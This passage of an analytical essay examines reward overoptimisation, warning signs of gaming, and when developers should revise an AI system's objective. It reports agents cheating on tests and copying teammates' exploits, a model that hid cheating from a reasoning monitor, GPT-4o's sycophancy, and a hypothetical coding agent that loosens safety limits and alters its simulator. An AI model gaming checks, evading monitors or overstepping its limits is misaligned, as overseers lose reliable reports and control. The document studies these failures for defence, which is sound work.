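The distance $d$ is how far the model's output has moved from where it started (the square root of a standard measure called the KL divergence), and $a$ and $b$ are constants that differ between methods. The place to stop is the peak of the curve. For best-of-$n$, the peak is at $d = a/(2b)$, half the distance at which the whole gain is lost. For reinforcement learning, it is at about 37% of the corresponding distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, then found that it predicted the results up to 60,000.

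Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the gold score, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. A language model five times larger did not overoptimise more, which surprised the researchers. Penalising drift from the starting model was no better than stopping training early, because the gold score at any given distance from that model was the same with or without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

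The falling curve also implies that the proxy is wrong in some systematic way that optimisation finds, like the irrelevant feature in Gans's third answer. If the proxy were the gold score plus well-behaved random noise, further optimisation would bring smaller and smaller gains but no losses.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. The decline isn't always smooth. Skalse and colleagues point to experiments from 2018 and 2022 in which the true reward collapsed suddenly while the proxy continued to climb. These curves also rely on a gold model, so they can't show how human raters would react to answers that fool them.

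### Warning signs

Few developers have a gold score for every output, but most can apply a better measure to a small sample and keep that measure out of training. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained models on a version of an automatic code checker that the models could exploit, and used a strict version only for auditing. The difference between the two pass rates shows how much of the apparent success is unearned. The best single warning sign of gaming is probably a held-out measure that stops rising while the proxy keeps climbing.

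Another sign of gaming is a falling correlation between the proxy reward and a measure of true quality. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) calculate this correlation over a moving window of recent outputs and call it the Goodhart Divergence Metric. It should be near 1 when the proxy is working and drift towards 0 or below when it isn't.

To test it, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, on yes-or-no legal questions. They used a deliberately bad reward that favored citing cases, using legal jargon and writing at length, and ignored whether the answer was correct. After training, accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7%, almost entirely because the share of replies ending with a clear yes or no fell from 90% to 11%.

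The correlation was close to 0 throughout, so it could not fall far enough to give a useful warning. The measure of true quality was also flawed. It gave 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, so a model that guesses at random scores the same on average as one that never answers. On the 320 test questions, this score would have fallen only from 0.10 to 0.03 while accuracy collapsed. Plain accuracy on a held-out set of 84 questions was more informative, falling from 50% to 33% in the first tenth of training. However, this evidence comes from only one model, one training run and a small sample.

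In Gans's example, the correlation has already dropped from 0.88 to 0.35 at a $\beta$ of 0.05, yet acceptability is much higher than at the start. Training has removed most of the bad answers that the proxy could detect, leaving mainly the cases it gets wrong. A fall in the correlation is therefore a good reason to read some outputs, but it doesn't prove that the system has become worse.

A measure meant to warn of gaming also has to be independent of the proxy. Sahoo and Shenk designed a score for how much a reply merely looked like good legal work, but the score depended almost entirely on length, which their reward already encouraged. Nearly every reply ended up scoring near the maximum, so the score could no longer separate good replies from bad ones.

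AI judges also overrate fluent writing. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, recommend tracking a judge's false-pass rate, the share of real failures that it accepts. On customer-service tasks, a judge with a rubric derived from known outcomes passed 11.5% of failures, compared with 17.3% for a judge with a generic rubric, but their overall accuracy did not differ significantly. That improvement came from only three cases, so the paper is more useful for its measure than for this result.

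A measure that is good at detecting gaming can stop working once it is added to the reward. In a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, a monitor that read a model's written reasoning could catch the model cheating on coding tasks. When the researchers added the monitor's verdict to the training reward and trained hard, the model kept cheating, but its reasoning no longer revealed it.

Some signs of gaming are visible without statistics. Users complain, or the system does something nobody asked for. In a well-known case from 2016, a program playing a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting bonus items instead of finishing the race. Its score was excellent, but a person watching would notice the problem in seconds.

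### How much current models game their measures

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts gaming by what the system exploits. The system may exaggerate surface features such as length or politeness, present made-up reasoning, exploit a judge's blind spots, or tamper with the tests and tools around it. Most of the recent numbers on gaming come from agents that write code, whose cheating is easiest to verify.

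Measured rates of gaming vary widely. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found that seven leading agents exploited them in 57.1% of runs. Prompts that stressed valid work lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted results they had recognised as invalid. On the very long software projects in *SWE-Marathon* (2026), 13.8% of 1,300 runs included an attempted exploit and 10.2% delivered one. The benchmark's automatic defences caught all 132 delivered exploits that the audit found, so none earned a reward, but the audit would also have missed any exploits that left no trace. Among models with 200 runs each, GPT-5.5 delivered an exploit in 26% of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%.

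*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, advises against combining such rates because they depend on how many opportunities the tasks offer and on what researchers count as an exploit. Comparisons within one study are safer. In a test of tool use cited in the survey, DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, a version with extra reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. This suggests that optimisation pressure makes gaming more common, at least in that family of models.

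Gaming has persisted as models have become more capable. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) found that confirmed violations across five suites of agent tasks generally rose from one model release to the next, up to the arrival of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Searching over more attempts also increases the risk, because it repeats best-of-$n$ overoptimisation on a larger scale. As Akhbari (2026) explains in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, a system that ranks thousands of attempts and keeps the top one is more likely to pick one that the score overrates.

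Agents can also pick up gaming from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one visible test had the wrong expected answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass the tests and told agents to write ABORT and explain if the task was impossible. Any agent that passed the faulty test had cheated.

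Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced most of this to one sentence in the team instructions, which explained that code passing the visible tests would be labelled "accepted". When lone agents were given an empty record and that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated despite an explicit rule against it. When they were given the empty record without the sentence, 4 of 68 did.

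Once the record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats still copied the approach. According to Vaid, the "accepted" label works as permission, and the record also shows agents a way to pass, which no honest program could do. An honest agent's warning in the team chat worked well if it came early. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, but 82% did when the record already showed it as accepted.

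In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the cheating did not always continue.

The results may not generalise far, because about 80% of the agents were the same OpenAI model and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials that showed it an accepted cheat. But Hu and colleagues found that an earlier Claude model was far more likely than GPT-5.5 to copy a teammate's exploit, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting. Still, the experiments show that testing an agent alone can badly underestimate gaming, and that every undetected exploit in a shared record may lead to more. Vaid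 recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

The best-documented case outside a laboratory is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

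On 29 April, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Three days later, it gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The model's training combined many reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the ratings had probably favoured agreeable answers.

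Before release, standard evaluations of the model's behavior had found no problems, and a small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares two versions on real users, seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but their concerns were about tone and style, and none of them specifically reported sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release process did not include a test for it. OpenAI relied on the evaluations and the A/B test over the testers' impressions, which it later described as the wrong decision.

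The A/B test tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other results, but the new reward signal had also trained the model to improve those ratings. To the extent that the test relied on them, a good result was weak evidence that the model was better. OpenAI does not spell out this problem. The expert testers were the more independent check.

OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the weekend. By Sunday it had decided the behavior was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

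OpenAI then announced that behavior problems, including deception and personality issues, could block a release even if the A/B results were good and the only evidence was a proxy measurement or testers' judgement. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a version before launch. It also promised to announce even small updates and list their known limitations. These changes are sensible, but OpenAI published no figures on the new signal's weight or on how much sycophancy increased, so outsiders can't check its explanation.

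### Loophole, omission or disagreement

How a developer should respond to evidence of gaming depends on the underlying problem. The measure may have a loophole or leave something out, or people may disagree about what they want.

A loophole lets a system get credit for something it did not do. Vaid's agents passed a test without writing a correct program, which nobody would call success, so the developer should patch the loophole. Akhbari describes several loopholes from an experiment in which AI agents did research on training methods. Some agents submitted both possible labels for a hidden example and worked out the right one from the scores, which a developer can prevent by not returning scores for single examples. Others ran a method many times with different random settings and reported only the best result, so the scorer should require several runs. The developer can check the diagnosis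 by closing the loophole and running the system again. If the held-out measure now rises along with the proxy, the loophole was probably the whole problem.

When the problem is an omission from the objective, the system really does what the objective counts, but everyone agrees that the result is bad. Sahoo and Shenk's model did write longer replies with more citations and jargon, so a more accurate word counter would have changed nothing. The measure needed a term for correct answers, with enough weight to offset the reward for length and style. A bare "yes" scored about −1.1 under their reward, and the trained model's long replies averaged about 1.0, so a correct answer would have to be worth more than 2 points for a short one to match that average. A list of omissions known at launch is a good place to start looking.

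A disagreement about the goal differs from gaming because better measurement can't resolve it. Two people may give an answer the same marks on every criterion, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and still rate it differently overall because they weight the criteria differently. A developer can test for this by asking people on both sides of a complaint to mark a few dozen outputs, first on each criterion and then overall. If their marks differ on the criteria, they may only need clearer definitions or better information. If only their overall marks differ, the dispute is about the goal, and the developer should hold a review.

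Real cases do not always fit one diagnosis. Sahoo and Shenk can't tell whether their model learned to avoid committing to an answer or simply ran out of tokens (words or parts of words) before reaching one. It had a limit of 256 tokens, the reward favoured using them all, and the answer was supposed to come last. If the limit was the problem, putting the answer first and capping the reward for length might be enough to fix it. Running the trained model with a higher limit would help show which explanation is right, but they have not yet done so.

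GPT-4o's sycophancy reflected mainly an omission in testing. OpenAI's written specification already discouraged sycophancy, but no release test measured it. Some users had liked the new version, though, and people differ over how much warmth they want from a chatbot, so more tests for sycophancy can't determine where support becomes flattery. OpenAI acknowledged these differences by promising a choice of personalities and saying that no single default could suit everyone.

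Repeated patching often suggests that the problem was misdiagnosed. If a similar exploit follows each fix, the measure probably leaves out something important. If the people affected object to the fix itself, the developer may have settled a disputed question without asking them. YouTube faced such a question when deciding whether to recommend flat-Earth videos. An engineer could treat viewers' high ratings of these videos as a flaw in the survey, but the viewers may have answered honestly. Whether to recommend the videos depends on what the service is for.

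Developers have an incentive to call every problem a loophole, because a patch is quick and leaves the objective unchanged. Often they are right, and reviewing the objective because of a broken test would waste everyone's time. Before applying a patch, they can write down what the system should have done and show it to a few people on each side of the complaint. If those people accept the description, the developers can apply the patch.

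## Deciding when to reopen the objective

An engineer can often patch a loophole in an afternoon. Reviewing the objective takes longer, and revising it disrupts everyone who relies on the old measure. But if a developer waits too long to revise it, the system will keep improving at the wrong task for months.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) uses a mathematical model to prove that, under certain conditions, any fixed objective that leaves something out eventually does harm. It also proves that regular revision can prevent this harm if other, fairly demanding conditions hold.

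### When a fixed objective ends in loss

In the model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, and more of each is better. Her utility $U(s)$ measures how good the world state $s$ is for her overall. Resources are limited, so the attributes can't all rise forever. She can't act herself, so she gives a robot a proxy that covers only $J < L$ of the attributes. The robot then keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as it can go.

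If this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. As long as the robot can lower an omitted attribute further, it can use the freed resources to raise the proxy. This isn't always a disaster, because the lowest possible value may be tolerable.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which optimising a proxy that omits some of the attributes a person values eventually takes utility below any given level. The first is that, for any level of utility, the states that are both possible and at least that good form a bounded region. Roughly, if the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, it reaches a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. When both conditions hold, the result follows whichever attributes the person picked and whatever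 algorithm the robot uses. If the first condition fails, the robot can maximise at least one incomplete proxy without this result.

Diminishing returns are the main reason to expect the first condition to hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

where $C$ measures the resources in use. Sensitivity is how much utility the person gains when the robot spends one more unit of resources on attribute $i$. If it falls towards zero as the attribute grows, then, with two more technical assumptions, the first condition holds.

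Suppose there are two attributes, $x$ and $y$, whose sum can't exceed 0, and utility is $-e^{-x}-e^{-y}$. The proxy is $x$ alone. Starting from $x=-1$ and $y=1$, utility rises from about −3.1 to −2 when both attributes are 0, then falls to about −20 at $x=3$ and about −22,000 at $x=10$. Increasing the proxy helps at first, so the person would have no reason to complain until $x$ passed 0.

The theorem gives no timescale for any of this. Many real attributes also have a floor, which can break the second condition. For example, the variety of what a video service shows people can't fall below zero. The damage is then limited, though it may still be large.

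### A worked example

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommender system whose designers care about four things: advertising revenue ($A$), engagement quality ($B$), content diversity ($C$) and community well-being ($D$). Utility is the sum of the four. User attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four attributes can't add up to more than 100. The service starts with a chronological or random ranking, which is good for diversity and well-being. The designers use $A+B$ as the proxy because revenue is easy to measure and engagement quality is feasible to measure.

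To simplify the arithmetic, suppose that no attribute can be negative, that $A$ and $B$ always equal the same number $a$, and that $C$ and $D$ always equal the same number $c$. If the system uses all its resources, $a^2+c^2=50$. It starts at $a=1$ and $c=7$.

| $a$ | $c$ | Proxy, $A+B$ | Utility, $A+B+C+D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 2 | 6.78 | 4 | 17.56 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.81 |
| 4 | 5.83 | 8 | 19.66 |
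| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.48 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the system gives up very little diversity and well-being for large gains in revenue and engagement. The trade-off gets steadily worse until, after $a=5$, the losses outweigh the gains, and utility ends lower than it started. This example only illustrates the pattern. It doesn't show the unlimited loss of Theorem 2, because the attributes can't fall below zero.

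Suppose the designers review the proxy at regular intervals. At each review they choose the two attributes with the highest sensitivity, and they switch the system off if all four are equal. If they review every time $a$ rises by one or two units, one of the reviews falls at $a=5$. They switch the system off there, at the maximum possible utility of 20.

If the designers review every three units, the first review comes at $a=4$. Revenue and engagement are still the most valuable at the margin, so they leave the proxy alone. By the next review, $a$ is 7 and utility is back to 16. The designers see that they have neglected diversity and well-being, so they switch the proxy to $C+D$. Three units later $c$ is 4, which is still less than $a$, so they continue, and after another three units $c$ is 7 and utility is 16 again. They could go on like this indefinitely, and each revision would look reasonable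 when they made it. If they had switched the system off at the first review, they would have kept a utility of 19.66.

### What regular revision can guarantee

The example assumes that the system never wastes anything. Without that assumption, revising the objective can't guarantee a gain in utility. From the starting point, a wasteful system could lower $c$ from 7 to 6 while raising $a$ only from 1 to 1.5. The proxy would rise from 2 to 3, but utility would fall from 16 to 15. The model puts no limit on how quickly a system could do this, so no review would come soon enough. By Proposition 3, the person's best option in the worst case is to switch the robot off immediately and gain nothing.

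Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which takes resources from an omitted attribute only when it uses all of those resources to raise the proxy. Theorem 3 then guarantees that, within some region around the current state, any increase in the proxy also increases the person's utility. This holds if the proxy covers the $J$ attributes with the highest sensitivities and values them exactly as the person does when all other attributes are held at their current levels.

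Proposition 4 turns this into a rule for reviews. If the robot changes the world at a speed below $\varepsilon$ and reviews come $\delta$ apart, the state of the world can move at most $\varepsilon\delta$ between them. As long as that distance stays within the region from Theorem 3, utility rises between each review and the next. So if a system becomes twice as fast, its developers have to review it twice as often or slow it down.

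The guarantee no longer holds when the $J+1$ highest sensitivities are all equal. In the worked example this happens at $a=c=5$, which is also the best possible state. In general it may happen before the best state is reached. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say their results don't show how much utility a person will gain.

They also consider a robot that keeps every omitted attribute unchanged. On its own, this would achieve nothing in the worked example, because the system already uses all its resources and has to take from diversity or well-being to raise anything else. It works much better when combined with revision. Suppose the proxy is $A+C$, one of the most sensitive attributes and one of the least, while $B$ and $D$ stay fixed. The system moves $A$ and $C$ to 5 each, for a utility of 18, and stops there because the proxy now counts both sides of the trade. Changing the proxy to $B+D$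 then raises utility to 20. The designers need only two proxies, and a late review does no harm. Proposition 5 proves that this approach always leads to the best possible state, but it requires a system that can keep every omitted attribute unchanged, and nobody knows how to build one reliably.

### The model's assumptions

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that people know what they care about most in the present state of the world. But even people who know this may be unable to act on it. The model limits only how many attributes a proxy can include, while in practice designers leave attributes out because they can't measure them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe community well-being, for example, as extremely hard to measure. If the service can score only $A$ and $B$, it can't switch to $C+D$ when it should, and a review can only stop the system or slow it down.

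To stop near $a=5$, the designers need only a rough idea of whether further losses of well-being are worth the revenue, not a well-being score for every video. A small survey might be enough for this, even if it is far too small to train on. Oversight metrics, which people watch but don't optimise, are therefore useful here even though they aren't part of the objective.

The model also leaves out the staff time and disruption involved in reviews. Suppose these reduce utility by 1 unit per review. Reviewing at every unit of $a$ takes four reviews to get from 1 to 5, which uses up the entire gain of 4. Reviewing every two units takes two reviews and leaves a gain of 2. A single review at $a=4$ that ends with the system switched off leaves 2.66, the best of the three, but the designers would have to know in advance that 4 was a good place to stop. When reviews use up much of the gain, stopping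 slightly early can be better than trying to find the exact peak.

Finally, the model includes only one person, who has settled preferences and can always change the proxy. When stakeholders disagree, there may be no single ranking of what matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave that case to future work.

There is some experimental evidence about repeated updates, which are narrower than a review. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on a small language model (410 million parameters). In each round they collected new comparisons of the latest model's answers and trained a new reward model. As in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a larger "gold" reward model replaced human raters.

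In the first round, the gold score eventually collapsed below zero as training continued. This no longer happened by the fourth round when the reward model was trained on the comparisons from every round combined and the language model was restarted each round. Most of the benefit came by the third round, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

Starting afresh mattered a lot. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued training the previous round's language model, it overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, even with a better reward model. Its average gold scores were no higher than zero in rounds three and four. This is worse than the overshoot in the worked example, where the designers could run the system backwards. It suggests that developers should keep a copy of the model from before each period of heavy optimisation, so that they can restart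 from it if they revise the objective late.

The gold model's preferences never changed, though, so the experiment can show how updating helps a developer approach a fixed target, but not whether people would choose a better one if they reconsidered the objective.

### Limiting how far a system optimises

A developer who can't review an objective often enough can limit how hard the system pursues it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that very capable systems will need such limits. They study objectives that score outcomes regardless of how the system achieves them.

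Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent for an electricity company. Its reward depends on having few outages and on passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then modifies the simulator so that its code still passes. These changes reduce the number of outages but increase the risk of a catastrophic blackout. An incompetent agent would be much safer, since it would struggle to get its changes accepted. The company could forbid this trick once it knew about it, but Marklund and colleagues think there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

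They measure how much a proxy reward $\hat r$ reveals about the true reward $r^*$ in bits, the unit of information in a single yes-or-no answer. Under their assumptions, a proxy that is safe for a highly capable agent must contain at least this many:

$$\mathbb{I}(r^*;\hat r)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{p}\; d_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(q)\big)$$

Here $V^\dagger$ is the lowest average reward that counts as safe, and $q$ is roughly the reward that would result from optimising an arbitrary goal. The KL term measures how far apart $V^\dagger$ and $q$ are, treating each as the probability of a yes-or-no event. $p$ is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most achievable outcome if it tried. When $p$ is small, each specific outcome is unlikely to be available, so the proxy has to rank a great many alternatives correctly.

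Suppose $V^\dagger$ is 0.5, $q$ is 0.01 and $p$ is one in a billion. The KL term is then about 2.3 bits, so the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits. A rater's choice between two answers provides at most one bit. Marklund and colleagues expect real requirements to be far higher, perhaps millions or billions of terabytes.

That estimate depends heavily on assuming that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, but people who dislike one blackout generally dislike others. Marklund and colleagues consider a version in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value. They argue that the information required would still be enormous, because similar outcomes are probably about equally hard to bring about. But this version rules out broad patterns in value across groups, which may exist. Marklund and colleagues also assume that what people want is independent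 of what is achievable. I think the bound is a good explanation of how capability could make a poor objective dangerous, but I wouldn't use it to estimate how much information a real system needs.

In the same paper, Marklund and colleagues prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They add a penalty for departing from default behaviour, much like the drift penalty in RLHF. Even if a proxy may contain only a tiny amount of information, some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure will then do better than the starting point. The only condition is that the possible default behaviours sometimes differ in quality. Likewise, in Gans's example with three answers, mild pressure improved the model and heavy pressure ruined it. However, the law only establishes that a good combination of proxy and pressure exists. It doesn't help a developer find that combination, or show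 that a particular proxy has a safe level of pressure.

The harm from extra pressure also depends on the kind of errors in the proxy. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), it depends mainly on how often the proxy is extremely wrong compared with how often outcomes are extremely good. As extreme errors become relatively more common, selecting for the highest scores goes from helpful to useless to harmful. A reward that occasionally gives a huge score to nonsense therefore needs a tighter limit than one that is slightly wrong everywhere.

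Limits on an AI system's capability also reduce the good it could do. Marklund and colleagues expect that continually updating the objective would allow more capability at the same risk, but they leave open when this would be enough to avert catastrophe. For now, a developer who wants to optimise harder should probably plan to review the objective more often.

### The case for leaving the objective alone

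Losing comparability between versions matters for safety as well as for research. Ziosi and colleagues report that many AI developers judge a new model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds relative to a baseline such as the company's previous model or a competitor's. If the baseline moves with every release, each increase can look acceptable while the total risk keeps growing. For example, seven releases that each add 10% would nearly double the risk. A fixed baseline would make the total increase obvious, so one is worth keeping even when the objective changes.

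Users also benefit from predictability. A business may have built its customer service around a model that gives short answers, and a revised objective that rewards thoroughness could suddenly disrupt that service. Predictability also matters to the people a system makes decisions about. Someone who spends a year improving her credit record can fairly complain if the lender then changes its criteria.

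Revisions can also damage parts of an objective that were working. The method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* adds a learned correction to a proxy reward. To avoid such damage, it pushes the correction towards zero wherever the proxy already ranks two outcomes as people do. The same caution makes sense when people revise an objective by hand.

Reopening an objective also invites pressure from interested parties. Advertisers want more weight on revenue, creators want whatever favours their own videos, and a product team may want a target it can reach by the end of the quarter. If the company will reconsider at any time, they all have a reason to keep asking. A rule that the objective stays fixed until March gives staff an easy way to refuse.

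The last problem is the ratchet effect, which economists know from Soviet planning. A factory that beat its quota one year would get a higher one the next, so its managers learned to hold back. Likewise, a contractor who could check 1,200 posts a day for harmful content will stop at 1,000 if a good month means a higher target. The effect depends on why the target changes. A company that adds an accuracy measure because it had forgotten about accuracy isn't punishing anyone for working quickly. Companies can reduce the problem by promising not to raise a target for a set period, or by revising it only in response to evidence about the goal.

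Most of these drawbacks come from changing the objective rather than reviewing it, so a company can review it more often than it revises it. Lobbying is the exception, because a review alone is enough to attract it.

### Commitment and flexibility

Economists have studied a similar choice in household saving. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) consider a person who plans how much to save but knows she will later be tempted to spend. She also expects to learn something useful in the meantime, such as how badly she needs the money. A strict commitment would protect her from temptation but prevent her from using what she learns.

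When she makes the plan, she values the outcome at $\theta U(c)+W(k)$, where $c$ is what she spends now, $k$ is what she saves, and $\theta$ is how urgent her present needs turn out to be. When she later chooses, she acts on $\theta U(c)+\beta W(k)$, where $\beta$ is at most 1 and a lower $\beta$ means stronger temptation. Nobody else can observe $\theta$, so she could always claim that her needs are urgent.

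Amador and colleagues prove that when $\theta$ can take only two values, she should commit to a single amount if $\beta$ is no greater than the low value divided by the high one. Suppose her $\beta$ is 0.6. If her needs are either 0.8 or 1.2, the ratio is 0.67, so she should commit. If they are either 0.5 or 1.5, the ratio is only 0.33, so she should keep some flexibility. The decision therefore depends on how strong the temptation is relative to how much her needs might vary.

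When $\theta$ can take any value within a range, the best plan always includes a minimum level of saving, and often needs nothing else. Above a certain level of spending, no need she could have would justify her choice, so letting her spend that much would only serve temptation. If there is no limit to how urgent her needs might become, this argument can fail, and complete flexibility is sometimes best.

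Amador and colleagues apply the same reasoning to governments, which learn about the value of public services but are biased towards spending. They give conditions under which a simple spending cap is the best rule. Halac and Yared extend the model to persistent shocks and likewise point out that no fiscal constitution can prescribe a policy for every contingency.

This work, though not about AI, carries over fairly well to a company whose managers learn about an objective's faults while also being tempted by revenue. It suggests limiting changes in one direction instead of freezing the objective. For example, managers of a video service might be free to adjust the weights as they learn, as long as the weight on viewers' satisfaction never falls below a floor.

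The comparison no longer holds if the company has misjudged whether its managers revise objectives too often or too rarely. Argyris found that organisations tend to avoid questioning their goals. Where that is the main bias, a rule that makes revision harder would reinforce it. It would then be better to commit to a review on a set date, whether or not anyone wants one.

The dilemma also depends on the information being private. Amador and colleagues note that if an outsider could verify the person's needs, the person could write them into the plan. International trade rules use this kind of verification. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) describes how governments may set tariffs freely below a negotiated cap but must verify their circumstances, at some cost, before exceeding it. An AI developer could similarly let engineers make small changes to weights on their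 own authority and require an independent check of the evidence for larger ones.

### What should trigger a review

The simplest trigger for a review is a date. Nobody has to admit that anything is wrong, and managers can't easily use good numbers as a reason to postpone. But the worked example shows that the need for a review depends on how far the system has moved, not how much time has passed. Six months may be fine for a recommender that changes slowly but far too long for a model that gets new training every week. Developers could instead schedule a review after a set amount of change, measured, for example, by how far the model's output has moved since the last review. They would still need to set a latest date for the review, because the world can change while the model stays the same.

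With a threshold, the company decides in advance to reconsider the objective if, say, satisfaction falls by a certain amount. If noise gives a weekly check a 5% chance of a false alarm, the company can expect two or three unnecessary reviews a year. Requiring two bad weeks in a row would cut this to about one every eight years, provided that the errors in different weeks are independent, and would delay a justified review by only a week.

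A threshold also covers only what someone thought to measure. In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tested a set of stopping rules for a language model that repeatedly revises its own answers. The process stops if quality barely improves for three cycles, if an answer breaks every constraint, if the model seems likely to lose earlier gains, or if it reaches the maximum number of cycles. It also stops if a "goal drift index" passes 0.44. The index combines changes in the answers' meaning, vocabulary, structure and overall distribution.

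On questions that test truthfulness, average drift was 0.35, well below the limit. Yet Sahoo and colleagues counted 170 violations of their constraints on 63 tasks, more than half of them fabrications. The index measures how much the answers have changed, and an answer can become false without changing much. The index also can't be used to tell whether the original goal was a good one, so at most it could prompt people to ask whether it was.

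A new capability or a new use is a reason to review the objective even when every metric looks good. For Marklund and colleagues' coding agent, passing the simulation tests is a reasonable proxy while the agent can't modify the simulator, but a terrible one once it can, and the test results wouldn't reveal the change. Developers should reconsider the objective before they give a system new tools or permissions, or offer it to a new group of users.

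AI companies already use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, and they could also review the objective when a model crosses one. Ziosi and colleagues warn that such thresholds are themselves a proxy, because they indicate that harm is possible but often neglect the circumstances that determine how likely or severe it would be. American aviation rules, by contrast, refer directly to harm, and a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing may occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Some risks, such as those to people's fundamental rights, may not show up in capability tests.

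Dissent can reveal problems that nobody knew to measure. OpenAI's expert testers felt that something was off about the sycophantic GPT-4o, even though the evaluations and the A/B test looked good. If the company had treated an unexplained objection from several testers as grounds for a review, it would at least have had to find out what was bothering them. Such a policy would cause delays, and the testers would sometimes be wrong.

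Dissent is also the easiest trigger to abuse. An organised group can send thousands of identical complaints, while people who gave up on a service, or who never used it but suffer its effects, may send none. The number of complaints is therefore a poor guide to whether the objective needs review. A better rule would require a specific objection from several unconnected people, and let a panel outside the product team decide whether it deserves a review. If the review leaves the objective unchanged, the company should record why and say what evidence would change its decision, so that the next person with the same complaint knows what to provide.

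## Asking people whether the objective is the right one

In the early 2000s, the American system for allocating donated kidneys considered how long patients had waited and how many extra years of life a transplant would probably give them. Both measures seemed reasonable, but people on the waiting list objected that counting extra years was unfair to older patients and that neither measure showed how urgently someone needed a kidney. After many rounds of public consultation, a formula with ten variables replaced the old one, and doctors and patient groups widely praised it. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) name the 20 years the process took as its only serious limitation.

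Doctors could answer some of the questions in that review with measurements, such as how long a transplanted kidney lasts in a 60-year-old. But they can't determine from medical data alone how many years of waiting should outweigh one extra year of life.

### Unknown standards and unsettled ones

*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) distinguishes normative uncertainty from normative indeterminacy. Under normative uncertainty, a right standard exists but we do not yet know it, so more evidence reduces the uncertainty. Under normative indeterminacy, no standard exists until people agree on one, and they can agree on every fact and still disagree about the objective.

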